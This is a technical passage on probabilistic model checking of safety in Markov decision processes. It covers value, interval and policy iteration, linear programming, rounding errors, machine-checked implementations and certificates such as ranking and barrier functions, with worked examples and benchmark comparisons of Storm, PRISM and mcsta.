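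In the running example, A is in layer 1, and B is in layer 2 because returning leads only to A. So I = 2, η^I = 0.0025, and the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.9975^500, or about 0.29. This bound is very loose, because even the policy that stays undecided longest, climbing and returning forever, has only about a 1 in 10^15 chance of lasting 1,000 steps.

In other models an agent can remain undecided for a very long time. Consider a machine that tosses a fair coin at every step and breaks down after 20 heads in a row. Here η = 0.5 and I = 20, since there is one undecided state for each run of heads from 0 to 19. The machine is sure to fail eventually, but this takes about 2.1 million tosses on average. The chance that it is still working falls to one half after about 1.5 million tosses, but the bound guarantees this only after about 14.5 million. The exponent I in the bound therefore reflects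 a real difficulty, and it limits the speed of numerical methods such as interval iteration, which converges to V* from above and below.

### Why reaching a goal is harder

When an agent maximises its probability of reaching a goal, end components can remain among the states whose values are still unknown. If the walker can wait at B, for instance, the ridge is certainly safe, but her best chance of reaching G from there is still 0.95, and a graph search can settle only values of 0 and 1. With v(G) = 1 and v(X) = 0, the equation for B becomes

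v(B) = max{0.95, v(A), v(B)}

and v(B) can be any number from 0.95 to 1. The least solution has 0.855 at A and 0.95 at B, which are the correct probabilities of reaching G. The greatest has 0.9 at A and 1 at B, which are the safety values, because it counts waiting for ever as a success.

The remedy is to collapse each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. This does not change the best chance of reaching the goal, because an agent inside the component can move to the state with the best exit. A component that has no exit and does not contain the goal becomes a failure state with value 0. At B, the collapse deletes the waiting action. In Haddad and Monmege's example, an agent can circle between two states, and the only way out reaches the target with probability 0.5. The correct value for both states is therefore 0.5, but before the collapse, a value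 of 1 for both also satisfies the equation.

To find the largest end components, a program deletes every action that may leave the current set of states, splits what remains into parts where an agent can get from any state to any other, and repeats this for each part. This takes polynomial time, but Hartmanns and Kaminski note that the transformed model needs extra memory, which is often already scarce for large models. The difficulty comes from the choice of actions. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) explains that in a Markov chain, it is enough to fix the value at 0 in the states that cannot reach the target.

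Checking that every policy is safe enough requires dealing with the end components first, because the check depends on the most dangerous policy, which maximises the probability of reaching a bad state. Finding the safest policy does not require this extra work.

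## Computing the safety value and bounding the error

The running example has only two undecided states, so we can solve its optimality equation by hand. A model with millions of states needs a program, and the user needs to know how far the program's answer may be from V*.

### Value iteration from above

Value iteration applies the Bellman operator again and again. For safety it starts from V₀, which is 1 in every state that is not bad, and produces the finite-horizon values V₁, V₂ and so on. At A these are

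1, 0.95, 0.925, 0.89, 0.8725, 0.86375, ...

and they tend to 0.855. From V₂ on, each update halves the remaining error, because a walker who climbs stays at A with probability 0.5.

A run that avoids bad states forever also avoids them for the first n steps, so every Vₙ is at least V*, and a program that stops early overstates safety. Most tools compute the risk, 1 − Vₙ, so stopping early makes them understate the minimal risk.

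One sweep takes time proportional to the number of transitions, and the program stores only one number per state. Many programs overwrite each value as soon as they compute the new one, which is called the Gauss–Seidel variant. If the program updates B before A, the second sweep gives 0.9025 at A instead of 0.925. The values are then no longer survival probabilities for a fixed number of steps, but they are still upper bounds on V* and usually fall faster.

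### A stopping rule that fails

The usual rule is to stop when an update changes no value by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.000001. This works well in the running example, where, from the third update onward, the latest change at A equals the remaining error.

Suppose a state S has one action, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.0000005, to a certainly safe state with the same probability, and otherwise back to S. The two exits are equally likely, so V*(S) = 0.5. The first update lowers the value from 1 to 0.9999995. This change is smaller than the tolerance, so the program stops and reports that S is almost perfectly safe.

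A smaller tolerance helps in this model, at a price. After n updates the value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999999ⁿ, which gives:

| Tolerance | Updates before stopping | Reported safety of S |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.9999995 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 1.6 million | about 0.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 3.9 million | about 0.51 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 6.2 million | about 0.501 |

The remaining error at S is about a million times the last change. Smaller exit probabilities make this factor larger, so for any tolerance there is a model on which the rule fails just as badly. Measuring the change relative to the current value does not help either.

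Hartmanns recounts in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) that model checkers used this rule for roughly a decade before Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that it does not guarantee an accurate result. Wimmer and colleagues had mentioned the problem in 2008, but without a concrete counterexample. Hartmanns and Kaminski observe that value iteration converges fast enough on most of the models people had studied for the reported value to be within the tolerance, which is one reason the problem went unnoticed.

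### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege solve the problem by running a second sequence from below. It starts at 1 in the certainly safe states and at 0 everywhere else, and uses the same Bellman operator. Its n-th value is the highest probability of reaching a certainly safe state within n steps while avoiding the bad ones, so it can never exceed V*. At A the two sequences are:

| Round | From below | From above | Gap |
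|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8275 | 0.925 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.84125 | 0.89 | 0.04875 |
| 4 | 0.848125 | 0.8725 | 0.024375 |
| 5 | 0.8515625 | 0.86375 | 0.0121875 |

The program stops when the gap between the bounds is no larger than the tolerance, which takes 19 rounds for a tolerance of 0.000001. The bounds are still correct if a user stops it earlier. After five rounds, for instance, V*(A) is between 0.851 and 0.864. Only the lower bound supports a claim that a policy with at least that level of safety exists.

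The graph search has to come first because V* is the only solution of the optimality equation once the certainly safe states are set to 1. Both sequences then converge to V*. After n rounds, the gap between them in a state is at most the highest probability of still being undecided after n steps. The previous section bounds this probability by (1 − η^I)ⁿ for nI steps, which guarantees a gap below 0.000001 at A after 11,040 rounds, although 19 are enough.

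At S the gap after n rounds is exactly 0.999999ⁿ, so interval iteration needs about 13.8 million rounds. The method is slow there, but the user can see from the interval how uncertain the result still is. After one round, the interval runs from 0.0000005 to 0.9999995.

A program that checks a threshold should test whether the threshold lies inside the interval. If it does, the program should continue or report that the answer is unknown. Hartmanns found that PRISM, Storm and mcsta, the Modest Toolset's model checker, all appeared to omit this test in 2021. No number of rounds can settle whether V*(A) is at least 0.855, because V*(A) is exactly 0.855 and the lower sequence never quite reaches it.

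### Faster ways to get both bounds

Sound value iteration gets its bounds from the probability that the agent is still undecided. Fix a policy and a number of steps k. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching a certainly safe state from s within k steps, and let y(s) be the probability of still being undecided after k steps. If u is the highest safety of any undecided state under this policy, then

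Safe(s, π) ≤ x(s) + y(s) · u

In the state where the safety equals u, this gives u ≤ x(s) / (1 − y(s)) if y(s) < 1. So u is at most the largest of these ratios over all undecided states. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a lower bound on the safety of every undecided state.

For S, one step gives x = 0.0000005 and y = 0.999999, so the ratio x/(1 − y) is exactly 0.5. Both bounds equal 0.5 after this single update, whereas interval iteration needs millions of updates to get close. With several undecided states, the ratios differ at first, and the program has to continue until the differences have little effect on the bounds.

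Choices between actions complicate this, because the best action for the next k steps depends on the value of being undecided afterwards. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) point out in *Sound Value Iteration* that a program cannot always compute the upper bound for k steps from its results for k − 1 steps. The extra bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode has a subtle omission, which shows up on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection.

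Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping criterion is met, then guesses the missing bound, which for safety is the lower one, and tests the guess. Any vector v with v ≤ Tv in every state is a lower bound on V*, so the test checks whether the guess satisfies this inequality.

Suppose the tolerance in the running example is 0.001. The usual rule stops after nine updates, with about 0.855547 at A and 0.95 at B. The program lowers both by 0.001 to get a guess of 0.854547 and 0.949. One update turns this into 0.854323 and 0.95. The value at A has fallen, so the guess fails the test. The next update gives 0.854662 and 0.95, and neither value has fallen. This proves that V*(A) is at least 0.854662, and it was already known to be at most 0.855547. The program took 11 vector updates, while interval iteration needs nine rounds of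 two updates each for the same tolerance.

The saving depends on a good guess. At S, every guess above 0.5 fails, so the program must keep iterating and guessing until its upper bound is close to 0.5. Hartmanns and Kaminski acknowledge that such cases may need many retries and that their method can be slower than interval or sound value iteration.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration improves a policy instead of a vector of numbers. It starts with any deterministic memoryless policy, computes its safety in every state, and switches to a better action wherever one exists. It repeats the last two steps until no switch improves the policy.

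Start the walker with her worst policy, "climb, then return":

| Policy | Safety at A | Safety at B | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| climb, return | 0 | 0 | to cross at A (0.8), to descend at B (0.95) |
| cross, descend | 0.8 | 0.95 | to climb at A (0.8275) |
| climb, descend | 0.855 | 0.95 | none |

The numbers in brackets are the values of the new actions if the agent follows the old policy afterwards. Taking a better action once and then returning to the old policy improves safety, and taking it every time improves safety at least as much. So the method never repeats a policy, and since there are finitely many policies, it stops. The safety of the final policy then satisfies the optimality equation, so it equals V*.

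The program finds the safety of one policy by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per undecided state. The system has a single solution because an agent leaves the undecided states with probability 1 under every policy. With exact arithmetic, the final answer has no error. The number of rounds is usually small, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the model.

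Many programs solve the linear equations only approximately, and the errors can add up to more than the solver's tolerance. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example, restated here in terms of safety. An agent chooses between two actions. Action a makes it permanently safe with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a bad state. Action b leads to a second state, from which the agent becomes permanently safe with probability δ/2, reaches a bad state with probability δ/2, and otherwise returns to the choice. Always choosing b gives a safety of 0.5.

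Let δ be 0.000002, and suppose the method starts with a. If the agent tries b once and then goes back to a, its safety is 0.1000008, so an exact program switches to b. A solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 may return 0.100001 for a. Then b looks worse, and the method stops with a policy whose safety is 0.1. Hartmanns and colleagues note that the method can avoid this by computing upper and lower bounds for each action and choosing an action only when its lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound.

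### The linear program

V* is also the solution of a linear program, which is the task of minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. With v fixed at 1 in the certainly safe states and at 0 in the bad states, the program for safety is:

minimise Σ v(s), summed over all undecided states s

subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over all next states s′, for every undecided state s and every action a available in s

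0 ≤ v(s) ≤ 1 for every undecided state s

The inequalities require v(s) to be at least as large as every action value computed from v. Any vector that satisfies them is at least V* in every state, because an agent starting in s cannot raise the expected value of v above v(s) by any choice of actions, and it ends in a state where v is 1 or 0. V* also satisfies the inequalities, so it has the smallest sum of all the vectors that do.

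For the running example we minimise v(A) + v(B) subject to

- v(A) ≥ 0.8
- v(A) ≥ 0.5 · v(A) + 0.45 · v(B)
- v(B) ≥ 0.95
- v(B) ≥ v(A)

The second inequality simplifies to v(A) ≥ 0.9 · v(B). The smallest possible v(B) is 0.95, and the smallest v(A) is then 0.855.

Linear programming is the only approach known to run in polynomial time, and it does so with interior-point methods. The older simplex method, which moves between corners of the region that the inequalities allow, can take exponential time but is often fast. The user can pass the problem to a ready-made solver and add linear constraints, for instance on several objectives at once.

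### How the methods compare in practice

The theory favours linear programming, but most tools use value iteration. *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2023) tests whether that choice is right by comparing floating-point and exact versions of all these methods in Storm and mcsta. It concludes that value iteration, especially the optimistic variant, is a sensible default. However, none of the models compared had non-trivial end components, meaning end components other than targets, dead ends and single states. The 2026 revision therefore repeats all the experiments on a more varied set of models.

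The new set has 80 test cases, of which 50 come from the standard collection, 18 are grid worlds and 12 were picked for their end components. In 35 cases the task is to compute a probability and in 45 an expected reward. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes. A result counted as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1% of the true value, which the researchers knew for 71 of the 80 cases. In Storm, the main methods did as follows:

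| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with the usual stopping rule | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy iteration, exact arithmetic | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi solver | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Value iteration, exact arithmetic | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Linear programming, exact SoPlex solver | 10 | 0 | 70 |

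Plain value iteration was the fastest, but guaranteeing an error bound added little time. Interval and optimistic value iteration solved more cases because they gave no wrong answers. Neither was clearly better than the other, and switching from Storm to mcsta made about as much difference as switching methods. *What is the best algorithm for probabilistic model checking* (2022), an earlier comparison of sound and optimistic value iteration, lists some reasons the tools differ: Storm is written in C++ and mcsta in C#, and Storm does more preprocessing.

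Storm can also split a model into groups of states that can all reach one another, and solve the groups one at a time, starting with those closest to the end. This raised the number of cases that exact policy iteration solved from 27 to the 50 in the table. The table's Gurobi figure is without this step, but Gurobi solved about 60 cases in a separate experiment that included it. Starting policy iteration from a policy found by a few rounds of value iteration also helped. Updating the states in a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than using Storm's default order.

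In mcsta, the methods with guarantees also gave wrong answers: 12 for interval iteration, 13 for sound value iteration and 2 for optimistic value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect bugs in the code that collapses end components. Finding the safest policy doesn't require that code, but an implementation can give wrong answers even when the algorithm is proven correct.

The ranking reversed on 200 models from a runtime monitoring application, which often send the agent back to its starting state. Value iteration gave many wrong results on these models, and policy iteration and linear programming did better.

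Hartmanns and colleagues also built a family of models for which every floating-point method gives wrong answers. Two chains of n states lead from the start, one to a bad end and the other to a good end. At each state the agent can move or jump. Moving takes it one step along the chain or back to the start, with equal probability. Jumping takes it to either end with equal probability. The minimal risk is 1/3. With n = 20 the model has only 41 states, yet plain value iteration in both tools gave a risk of 0.247, and so a safety of 0.753 instead of 0.667. Gurobi was correct up to n = 18 and floating-point policy iteration up to n = 20. Beyond that, both gave a risk of about 0.5. With a stricter tolerance Gurobi was correct up to n = 28, but at every tolerance they tried, it failed once the chains were long enough. Storm gave the right answer using exact arithmetic, but took longer.

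According to Hartmanns and colleagues, every model checker in the QComp tool competition uses some variant of value iteration by default, but that variant may not guarantee a bound on the error. In Hartmanns's 2021 tests, PRISM 4.7 used the unsafe stopping rule unless the user chose otherwise. Storm 1.6.4 had a separate option for methods with guarantees, and mcsta 3.1 let the user select interval iteration by name. Defaults change between versions, so it is safest to choose the method explicitly.

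### Rounding errors

The analysis so far assumes exact arithmetic, but most programs store each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits. Even 0.1 must be rounded in this format. A rounding error this small is harmless in one calculation, but errors can accumulate over the billions of calculations that value iteration may perform.

Exact fractions avoid rounding, but they need more digits after every update. The exact values at A, for example, are 0.86375, 0.859375, 0.8571875 and so on, each one digit longer than the last. In a large model, computing with such long numbers soon takes too much time and memory, which is why exact value iteration solved only 25 of the 80 cases above.

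Hartmanns gives an example, adapted from Wimmer and colleagues, in which rounding changes the answer to a yes-or-no question. In a small Markov chain, the probability of reaching a target is 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, and the question is whether it is at most 0.5. The correct answer is no, but in 64-bit floating point the probability rounds to exactly 0.5. PRISM and Storm returned yes by default. With interval iteration, PRISM's answer depended on the tolerance, and mcsta's was wrong. Storm's answer was wrong even with its option for guaranteed methods. PRISM and Storm were correct with exact arithmetic.

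A difference of 10⁻¹⁸ in a risk rarely matters by itself, but rounding is more serious when it changes how the model behaves. Suppose that S moved to the bad state and to the safe state with probability 10⁻¹⁷ each, and otherwise stayed where it was. The probability of staying would round to 1, and value iteration from above would always return a safety of 1, although the true value is still 0.5. Hartmanns points out that models of communication protocols often contain long chains of retries, where the product of ordinary probabilities becomes very small.

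His remedy is to control the direction of rounding, which modern processors allow. The program rounds every calculation for the lower sequence down and every calculation for the upper sequence up, so the true value always stays between them. If rounding errors become large, the two sequences stop before they meet, and the user gets a wide interval instead of a wrong number. This takes no extra memory for the values, because interval iteration already keeps two sequences. With more precise numbers alone, the same problem would still occur at smaller differences.

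### An implementation with a machine-checked proof

The wrong answers from mcsta came from handwritten code for algorithms with proofs on paper. Kohlen and colleagues removed both sources of error for interval iteration using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every proof step. They first proved that, with exact real numbers, the two sequences bracket the true probability and converge to it. Then they turned the algorithm into low-level code in stages, proving at each stage that the result was still correct.

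They proved that each operation, when rounded in the right direction, turns lower bounds into lower bounds and upper bounds into upper bounds. They did not try to bound the size of the rounding errors. If 3 is a lower bound for one number and 4 is a lower bound for another, either number could be larger, so the stopping test compares an upper bound with a lower bound.

The final theorem proves that the code that runs on the machine returns true lower and upper bounds. It does not guarantee that the bounds come close together, because rounding could prevent that. To test whether rounding does so in practice, Kohlen and colleagues built the code into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark cases with between 1 million and 100 million states. The bounds came within a tolerance of 0.000001 in every case, and no run reached the 10-minute time limit.

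Earlier verified programs were often far slower than ordinary ones, partly because they used exact arithmetic. This one was about as fast as the two unverified versions in mcsta, one written in C# with ordinary rounding and the other in C with safe rounding. It used about 20% more memory than the C# version and almost the same as the C version.

The proof covers only the iteration. The code that reads the model, builds its states and simplifies its graph is still unverified, and an error there could make the program compute correct bounds for the wrong model. Kohlen and colleagues plan to verify the simplification step next. They also discuss checking each result instead of verifying the program that produced it. The checker would probably be simpler than the solver, and developers could keep improving the solver without redoing its proof.

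## Proving a lower bound on safety with a certificate

A certificate is extra output that lets someone check an answer without trusting the program that computed it. For a lower bound on V*, the certificate is a list of numbers, one per state, and checking it takes about as much work as one update of value iteration.

### One inequality per state

Let v be a vector that assigns every state a number between 0 and 1, with 0 in the bad states. Suppose that in every state at least one action a satisfies

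v(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over all next states s′

Then V*(s) ≥ v(s) in every state s. Starting from s, the policy that always takes the action with the largest sum avoids bad states with probability at least v(s).

We can prove both claims by following this policy from s. At each step, the expected value of v at the next state is at least its current value, so after n steps the expected value of v is still at least v(s). Since v is 0 in bad states and at most 1 elsewhere, its expected value is at most the probability that the agent is outside the bad states after n steps. Bad states are absorbing, so this is the probability of avoiding them for all n steps. This probability is at least v(s) for every n, so the probability of avoiding bad states for ever is also at least v(s). V*(s) is at least as large as the safety of any one policy, so it is also at least v(s).

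Suppose a solver returns the vector A = 0.8, B = 0.9, G = 1, X = 0 for the running example. The check goes as follows:

- At A, crossing gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and climbing gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.805. The larger is at least 0.8.
- At B, descending gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which is at least 0.9.
- At G, the agent stays where it is, so the sum is 1.
- X is bad and has the value 0.

The walker can therefore be safe with probability at least 0.8 from A and 0.9 from B. Choosing the action with the largest sum in each state gives the policy "climb, then descend", which is actually safe with probability 0.855 from A and 0.95 from B. The proof works for any policy that takes only actions satisfying the inequality. Crossing barely satisfies it at A, so the same vector also certifies "cross, then descend".

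The checker does not need to know which states are certainly safe, because the inequality at G already confirms the value 1 there.

A vector can fail the check even if all its numbers are true lower bounds, so a failed check shows that the proof is faulty, but the bound may still be true. For example, A = 0.85 and B = 0.5 are both below the true values, V*(A) = 0.855 and V*(B) = 0.95, but the check fails because the best sum at A is 0.8, which is less than 0.85. Raising B to 0.95 repairs the certificate, because the sum for climbing becomes 0.8525, which is more than 0.85.

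### Why an upper bound needs more

Reversing the inequality, so that v(s) must be at least as large as the sum for every action, is not enough to prove an upper bound. The vector with 0 in every state satisfies the reversed inequality, but V*(G) is 1. The optimality equation has many solutions and V* is the greatest, so a vector can satisfy the inequality and still be too low.

Chatterjee and colleagues close this gap with a ranking function r, which assigns each state a whole number or infinity. In every state that is not bad, it must satisfy

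r(s) ≥ 1 + max over actions a of (min of r(s′) over the states s′ that a may lead to)

Every state with v(s) < 1 must also have a finite rank. The distances from the graph search meet the first condition, and larger numbers may too. As in the graph search, a finite rank proves that a state is not certainly safe, because every action there can lead to a state of lower rank.

An upper certificate for the running example has the values A = 0.86, B = 0.95, G = 1 and X = 0, with ranks 1, 2, infinity and 0 respectively. At A, climbing gives 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.8575 and crossing gives 0.8, both below 0.86. At B, descending gives 0.95 and returning gives 0.86, neither above 0.95. Only G has an infinite rank, and its value is 1. So V*(A) is at most 0.86, and the repaired lower certificate proves that it is at least 0.85.

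Every certainly safe state has infinite rank, so v must be 1 there. Therefore v satisfies the inequalities of the linear program for V*, and any vector that satisfies them is at least V* in every state.

A ranking function is also necessary for some claims about the most dangerous policy:

| Claim | Condition on v | Ranking function |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy is safe with probability at least v(s) | v(s) is at most the sum for some action | Not needed |
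| No policy is safe with probability above v(s) | v(s) is at least the sum for every action | Needed, for all actions |
| Every policy is safe with probability at least v(s) | v(s) is at most the sum for every action | Not needed |
| Some policy is safe with probability at most v(s) | v(s) is at least the sum for some action | Needed, using only actions that satisfy the condition on v |

In both cases that need a ranking function, the claim is that the agent will fail often enough, so the proof must show that the agent cannot postpone failure forever.

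### Certificates from Storm

Chatterjee and colleagues list four reasons to distrust a model checker: programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in outside libraries such as linear programming solvers. A certificate protects against all four if the program that checks the certificate is correct. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates imply the claimed bounds, and used Isabelle to generate a certificate checker that computes with exact fractions. The code that builds the MDP from its description and the code that reads the files are still unverified.

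They also changed Storm to produce certificates. For each model, Storm computes an upper and a lower certificate that differ by at most one part in a million in every state, then checks them with exact fractions. Policy iteration with exact arithmetic gives both certificates with almost no extra computation, since exact values satisfy the inequality in both directions. The vectors from interval iteration also satisfy the inequalities in theory, but rounding errors often make them fail the check.

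To see why, suppose that crossing were the only action at A. V*(A) would then be 0.8, and value iteration from below would reach it in one step. The 64-bit floating-point number closest to 0.8 is too large by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so v(A) would be larger than 0.8 and the check with exact fractions would fail.

One remedy is safe rounding, which Hartmanns proposed for interval iteration. Another is smoothing, which moves each value only part of the way to its update:

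new v = γ · v + (1 − γ) · Tv, with γ at least 0 and less than 1

Smoothing does not change which vectors are certificates, because v ≤ γ · v + (1 − γ) · Tv holds exactly when v ≤ Tv. However, it makes the values approach their limit gradually, which leaves some room for rounding errors. With γ = 0.9, the lower sequence at A becomes 0.08, 0.152, 0.2168 and so on. It takes 132 updates to get within one part in a million of 0.8, when v(A) is still safely below 0.8.

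Chatterjee and colleagues tested these methods on 447 benchmark instances, which covered probabilities and expected rewards. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute time limit.

| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
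| Interval iteration, smoothing with γ = 0.9 | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding and γ = 0.05 | 338 | 44 | 65 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding and γ = 0.8 | 342 | 38 | 67 |
| Policy iteration, exact arithmetic | 351 | 0 | 96 |

With ordinary rounding, 57% of the certificates that interval iteration produced were invalid. An error in the last digit is enough to invalidate a certificate, so an invalid certificate does not imply a badly wrong answer. Safe rounding repaired only some of them. One likely reason is that Storm first converts the model's probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers, so the iteration runs on a slightly different model from the one the checker uses.

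Smoothing recovered far more certificates but also left more runs without a result. Exact policy iteration and interval iteration failed on different models. Between them, exact policy iteration and the combination with γ = 0.05 certified 396 of the 447 instances, or 89%.

Producing a certificate usually less than doubled the running time of exact policy iteration. For the combination with γ = 0.05, producing a certificate took 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Runs on models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and runs on models with more than 10 million usually timed out. The verified checker needed a few seconds for models with about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, much of it spent reading the files. The certificates also helped Chatterjee and colleagues find bugs in their own changes to Storm.

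### Continuous states and barrier functions

A temperature or a position can take infinitely many values, so a certificate for it must be a function instead of a list. *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry, 2008) gives the recursion for finite-horizon safety in systems that combine continuous quantities, such as a temperature, with discrete ones, such as whether a heater is on. It has the same form as the recursion for Vₙ, with integrals in place of sums. A program cannot carry it out exactly, because it would have to find the best action at uncountably many points. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that the two main workarounds, barrier functions and division into cells, approximate this same recursion.

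A stochastic barrier function w gives an upper bound on risk. It must meet three conditions:

- w(x) is never negative.
- w(x) is at least 1 in every bad state.
- In every state with w(x) < 1, some action makes the expected value of w at the next state at most w(x).

A policy that takes such actions has a risk of at most w(x) when it starts from x. The last condition makes w a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. In a finite MDP, setting v = 1 − w turns this condition back into the inequality for v. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) scales the function differently. To prove a safety probability of at least p, the function must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in the bad states. This scaling does not work for p = 1, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

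As an example, let x be the pressure in a tank, as a fraction of the pressure at which the tank bursts. At each step, an operator opens or closes a valve. If the valve is open, the pressure is equally likely to be multiplied by 0.5 or 1.4. If it is closed, the two factors are 0.9 and 1.3. Take w(x) = x, so that w is at least 1 when the tank bursts. With the valve open, the expected next value of w is 0.95x, which is no more than x. So if the operator keeps the valve open, a tank that starts at x = 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever bursting. With the valve closed, the condition fails because the expected next value is 1.1x, which is more than x.

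Choosing w(x) = x^1.46 lowers the bound on the risk at x = 0.1 to about 3.5%. With this function, opening the valve multiplies the expected value of w by about 0.999, which is still allowed.

When every state leaks, no barrier function can prove a useful bound over unlimited time. For H steps, however, the expected value of w may rise by a small amount β per step. If w is at most η at the start, the probability of safety is at least

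1 − (η + βH)

Laurenti and Lahijanian consider a point on a line that moves at each step by Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps. The function w(x) = x² is at least 1 outside the safe interval and at most 0.0625 at the start, and its expected value rises at each step by 0.01, the variance of the noise. The probability of staying safe is therefore at least 1 − (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8375.

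The true probability is about 0.99, so the bound is far from tight. Laurenti and Lahijanian report 0.8275 for a fourth-degree polynomial found by numerical optimisation. A function that is 0 in the safe interval and 1 outside it gives no useful bound. At the edge of the interval, the chance of leaving in the next step is about one half, and β applies this worst case to every step, even when the point is near the middle.

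### Finding and checking a barrier function

The usual method is to choose a form for w, such as a polynomial of fixed degree, and have a program search for suitable coefficients. If the system's equations are polynomial in the state and linear in the noise, the search can become a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers handle well. Mallik and Žikelić pass the conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula. They also allow transition probabilities to depend on unknown parameters, by treating each parameter as a state variable that never changes. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) derives finite-horizon barrier functions from dynamic programming.

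Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, and sometimes takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In an example by Mallik and Žikelić, a random walk starts between 2 and 3 and must not go above 90. At each step, the policy adds a number a between 0 and 0.6, while the system adds a parameter u between −0.25 and −0.125 and noise with an average of −0.25. They present a function that increases linearly with position as proof that every policy is safe with probability at least 0.1. With a = 0, the walk drifts down and the expected value of the function falls, as it should. But with a = 0.6 and u = −0.125, the walk drifts up by 0.225 per step and the expected value rises. As printed, the certificate therefore proves the bound for a policy that always chooses a = 0, but not for every policy.

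A neural network can replace the polynomial when the dynamics are too complicated. A program trains the network to satisfy the conditions at many sample points, but this doesn't prove that they hold at the points in between. A separate verifier must then check the whole region, and any violations it finds become new training data. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) covers such proofs, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking certificates while the system runs.

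Reinforcement learning already produces functions that resemble certificates. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) start from a policy that meets its specification with probability 1. They give a reward of 1 for each step spent in suitable states and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). Under some further conditions, such as a bound on the expected time to reach the rewarded states, this maximum minus the policy's expected total is a supermartingale certificate.

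Abate and colleagues confirmed this on a small grid world, where they could compute the expected totals exactly and compare them with PRISM's results. They suggest that learned value functions could provide certificates for large or continuous systems, but a learned function is approximate and would still need to be checked. Their theorems cover only policies that succeed with probability 1, so they would not certify a safety probability of 0.855.

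### Cutting the space into cells

Instead of using a barrier function, one can divide the state space into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state. The simplest version picks a representative point in each cell and uses its transition probabilities for the whole cell. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) gives an error bound for this method that is proportional to both the cell size and the number of steps. Because the bound grows without limit as the number of steps increases, it gives no guarantee over unlimited time.

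An interval MDP avoids this problem. For every cell, action and next cell, the program computes the lowest and highest transition probabilities over all points in the cell. To get a lower bound on safety, it then assumes the worst probabilities within these limits.

Suppose an action can lead from one cell to three others:

| Next cell | Safety so far | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
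| Safe | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Uncertain | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. In the worst case, the bad cell gets as much of it as its limit allows, 0.15, and the uncertain cell gets the remaining 0.1. The action's value is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.79. In the best case, the safe cell gets 0.2 and the uncertain cell 0.05, which gives 0.96. The program repeats this calculation for every cell and action, and in each cell chooses the action with the highest worst-case value. Smaller cells narrow the gap between the worst-case and best-case values, because the transition probabilities vary less within each cell.

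The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 cells and a seven-dimensional one needs 10¹⁴. Wooding and Lavaei's tool, IMPaCT, spreads the work over many processors or graphics cards. Their case studies include models of a robot (two dimensions), a vehicle (three), room temperatures (five) and a building automation system (seven). The largest case study has 14 dimensions. Parallel computing divides the running time by at most the number of processors, so high-dimensional systems still require coarse cells.

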